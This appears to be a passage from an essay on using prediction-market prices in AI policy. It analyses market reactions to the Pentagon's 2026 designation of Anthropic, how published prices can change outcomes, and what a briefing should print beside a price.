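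Google still has Schwarz's internal market, so companies haven't completely abandoned the idea. AI forecasters might avoid some of these problems, since a company can ask them for a private forecast without recruiting hundreds of employees, but they wouldn't help when a manager doesn't want to know the answer.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's decision in early 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" is a good test of what a policymaker can learn from prediction market prices about AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic said the designation would affect only work on Pentagon contracts.

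Anthropic uses data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and at least two of these companies have military contracts. If Hegseth was right, Anthropic could lose the computers it needs to train and run its models. If Anthropic was right, it would lose perhaps a tenth of its business, by Alexander's rough estimate in *Mantic Monday*.

Anthropic's shares weren't publicly traded, so Alexander looked instead at the Polymarket contract on a $500 billion valuation in 2026 and at a contract on the site Ventuals. The Ventuals contract is meant to track the company's value and settles when Anthropic goes public.

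| Market | Before | Lowest point | After the rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, chance of a $500 billion valuation | 90% | 76% | 83% |
| Ventuals, expected value | $550 billion | $475 billion | $550 billion |

Without the market, Alexander wouldn't have considered that the designation might barely harm Anthropic, and the prices more or less convinced him. A Pentagon official who expected the designation to cripple the company could have learned within days that traders disagreed.

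The Ventuals price recovered completely, but the Polymarket price regained only half of its fall. The chance that Anthropic would miss $500 billion had risen from 10% to 17%.

The 83% also combines two different futures. Another market gave a 28% chance that the designation would last. Suppose that Anthropic's chance of reaching $500 billion would return to 90% if the courts overturned it. The chance if the designation lasted, x, then follows from

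0.72 × 90% + 0.28 × x = 83%

This gives x = 65%. The dispute had also brought Anthropic a lot of publicity, and its Claude app had risen from 120th place in the App Store in January to first. If the publicity had raised the chance without the designation to 95%, x would be only 52%. The prices are therefore consistent with a lasting designation doing serious damage. Much of the optimism may have come from traders expecting the courts to step in, so an official would have been wrong to take 83% to mean that such designations don't hurt AI companies.

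The prices were even less helpful on other questions. A military contractor deciding whether to stop using Claude needed a lawyer's opinion. A senator might have wanted to know whether the armed forces would suffer from losing Claude, or whether other AI companies would now accept contract terms they would otherwise refuse, but a company's valuation doesn't show either one.

By November, traders expected Anthropic to go public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Their calm in the spring looks justified, though rapid growth in demand for AI could have hidden considerable harm.

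### When a price changes the event

Publishing a price can make the outcome it implies more likely. Suppose the Polymarket price for Anthropic had fallen to 30% and stayed there. Customers might have signed with a rival, and investors might have demanded better terms, which would have made a low valuation more likely. Each of them may have had private doubts, but they would have learned from the public price that others did too.

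Prediction market prices may have influenced Joe Biden's decision to withdraw in 2024. Nechepurenko reports that the chance of withdrawal on Polymarket rose from about 19% before Biden's June debate to about 50% the next day, but acknowledges that nobody has separated the market's effect from that of the debate and the polls. Nechepurenko expects prices to affect donors, officials and journalists far more than ordinary voters, and mainly when a price change lasts and people trust the market.

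He also argues that markets can have the most influence when they are least reliable. Polymarket's election market got the most attention between June and August 2024, when fairly small trades could still move the price far. By the election, the same amount of trading moved it less than a tenth as far. Something similar could happen with a new AI market if a dramatic incident attracts journalists before it attracts many traders.

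Sometimes a person deliberately changes the event being predicted. Traders had bet about $50,000 on which words would come up in an earnings call at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. At the end of the call, chief executive Brian Armstrong read out a list of the words. He later described this as trolling, but an AI executive could just as easily decide the outcome of a contract on what their company will announce.

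A price can also make an event less likely. When DARPA cancelled its program in 2003, it asked whether a market could survive if the authorities used it to prevent attacks. Suppose a major AI-run cyberattack has a 40% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it strengthens its defenses, which it will do only if the price is above 30 cents.

In that case, no price is correct. If the contract trades at 40 cents, the government acts and the contract is worth only 10 cents, but if it trades at 10 cents, the government does nothing and the contract is worth 40 cents.

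A gradual response solves this problem. Suppose that the government does more as the price rises, and that each extra cent reduces the chance of an attack by 0.6 percentage points. A price of 25 cents is then correct:

40% − 0.6 × 25% = 25%

But the 25% chance of an attack already reflects the government's response. If an official decided that 25% was low enough to stop spending on defenses, the chance would rise back toward 40%.

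A market is also harder to judge afterwards if somebody acted on its price. If a price of 40 cents leads the government to prevent an attack, the forecast gets a worse Brier score than a price of 5 cents that nobody noticed. Anyone scoring markets on AI risks should find out whether somebody acted on the warning.

### What a briefing should print beside a price

Newspapers and governments can use the same checklist for quoting a price. A policy briefing should also give reasons and connect the number to a decision. Here is an invented example for a hospital group that may delay buying AI software until Model X comes out.

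| Item | What to print |
|---|---|
| Wording | Lab A releases Model X before 1 March. A release to some paying members counts, but a closed beta does not. |
| Date | 10 a.m. on 12 January, on a real-money exchange |
| Price and spread | Bid 42¢, ask 45¢ |
| Depth | Very thin. A trader with about $250 could move the midpoint by five cents. |
| Reasons | Our analyst's view: Lab A is hiring staff for a February launch, but its chips may arrive late. |
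| Second source | An AI forecaster gave 55% that morning, without seeing the price. |
| Decision | Delay the purchase if the chance is above 60%. Both estimates are lower, but one is close. Check again on 1 February. |

A briefing should attribute the reasons given for a price to the analyst, by name or office, because the price doesn't show why traders bet as they did. In the Anthropic case, the most useful information was probably Alexander's explanation of the two legal interpretations and of the cloud companies' interest in protecting their investments. But the traders may have had other reasons, and a briefing shouldn't present an analyst's guess as theirs.

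The second source should be as independent of the price as possible. An AI forecaster that has looked up the price does not qualify, and two newspapers that quote the same exchange count as one source. If the sources disagree, the briefing should print both numbers and give the most likely reason for the gap.

When an exchange lists several thresholds, printing them all can be much more useful than choosing one. In an example from Diercks and colleagues, a contract on an interest rate above 4% cost 40 cents and one on a rate above 4.25% cost 22 cents, which implies an 18% chance that the rate would end up between the two. A briefing on customer service jobs could do the same with the 5%, 10% and 20% contracts. The most extreme thresholds need a warning because they are often thinly traded and their prices may be out of date.

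If the reader's decision could affect the outcome, the briefing should say so next to the price. A minister who sees a 25% chance of a cyberattack needs to know whether traders are assuming she will strengthen the country's defenses.
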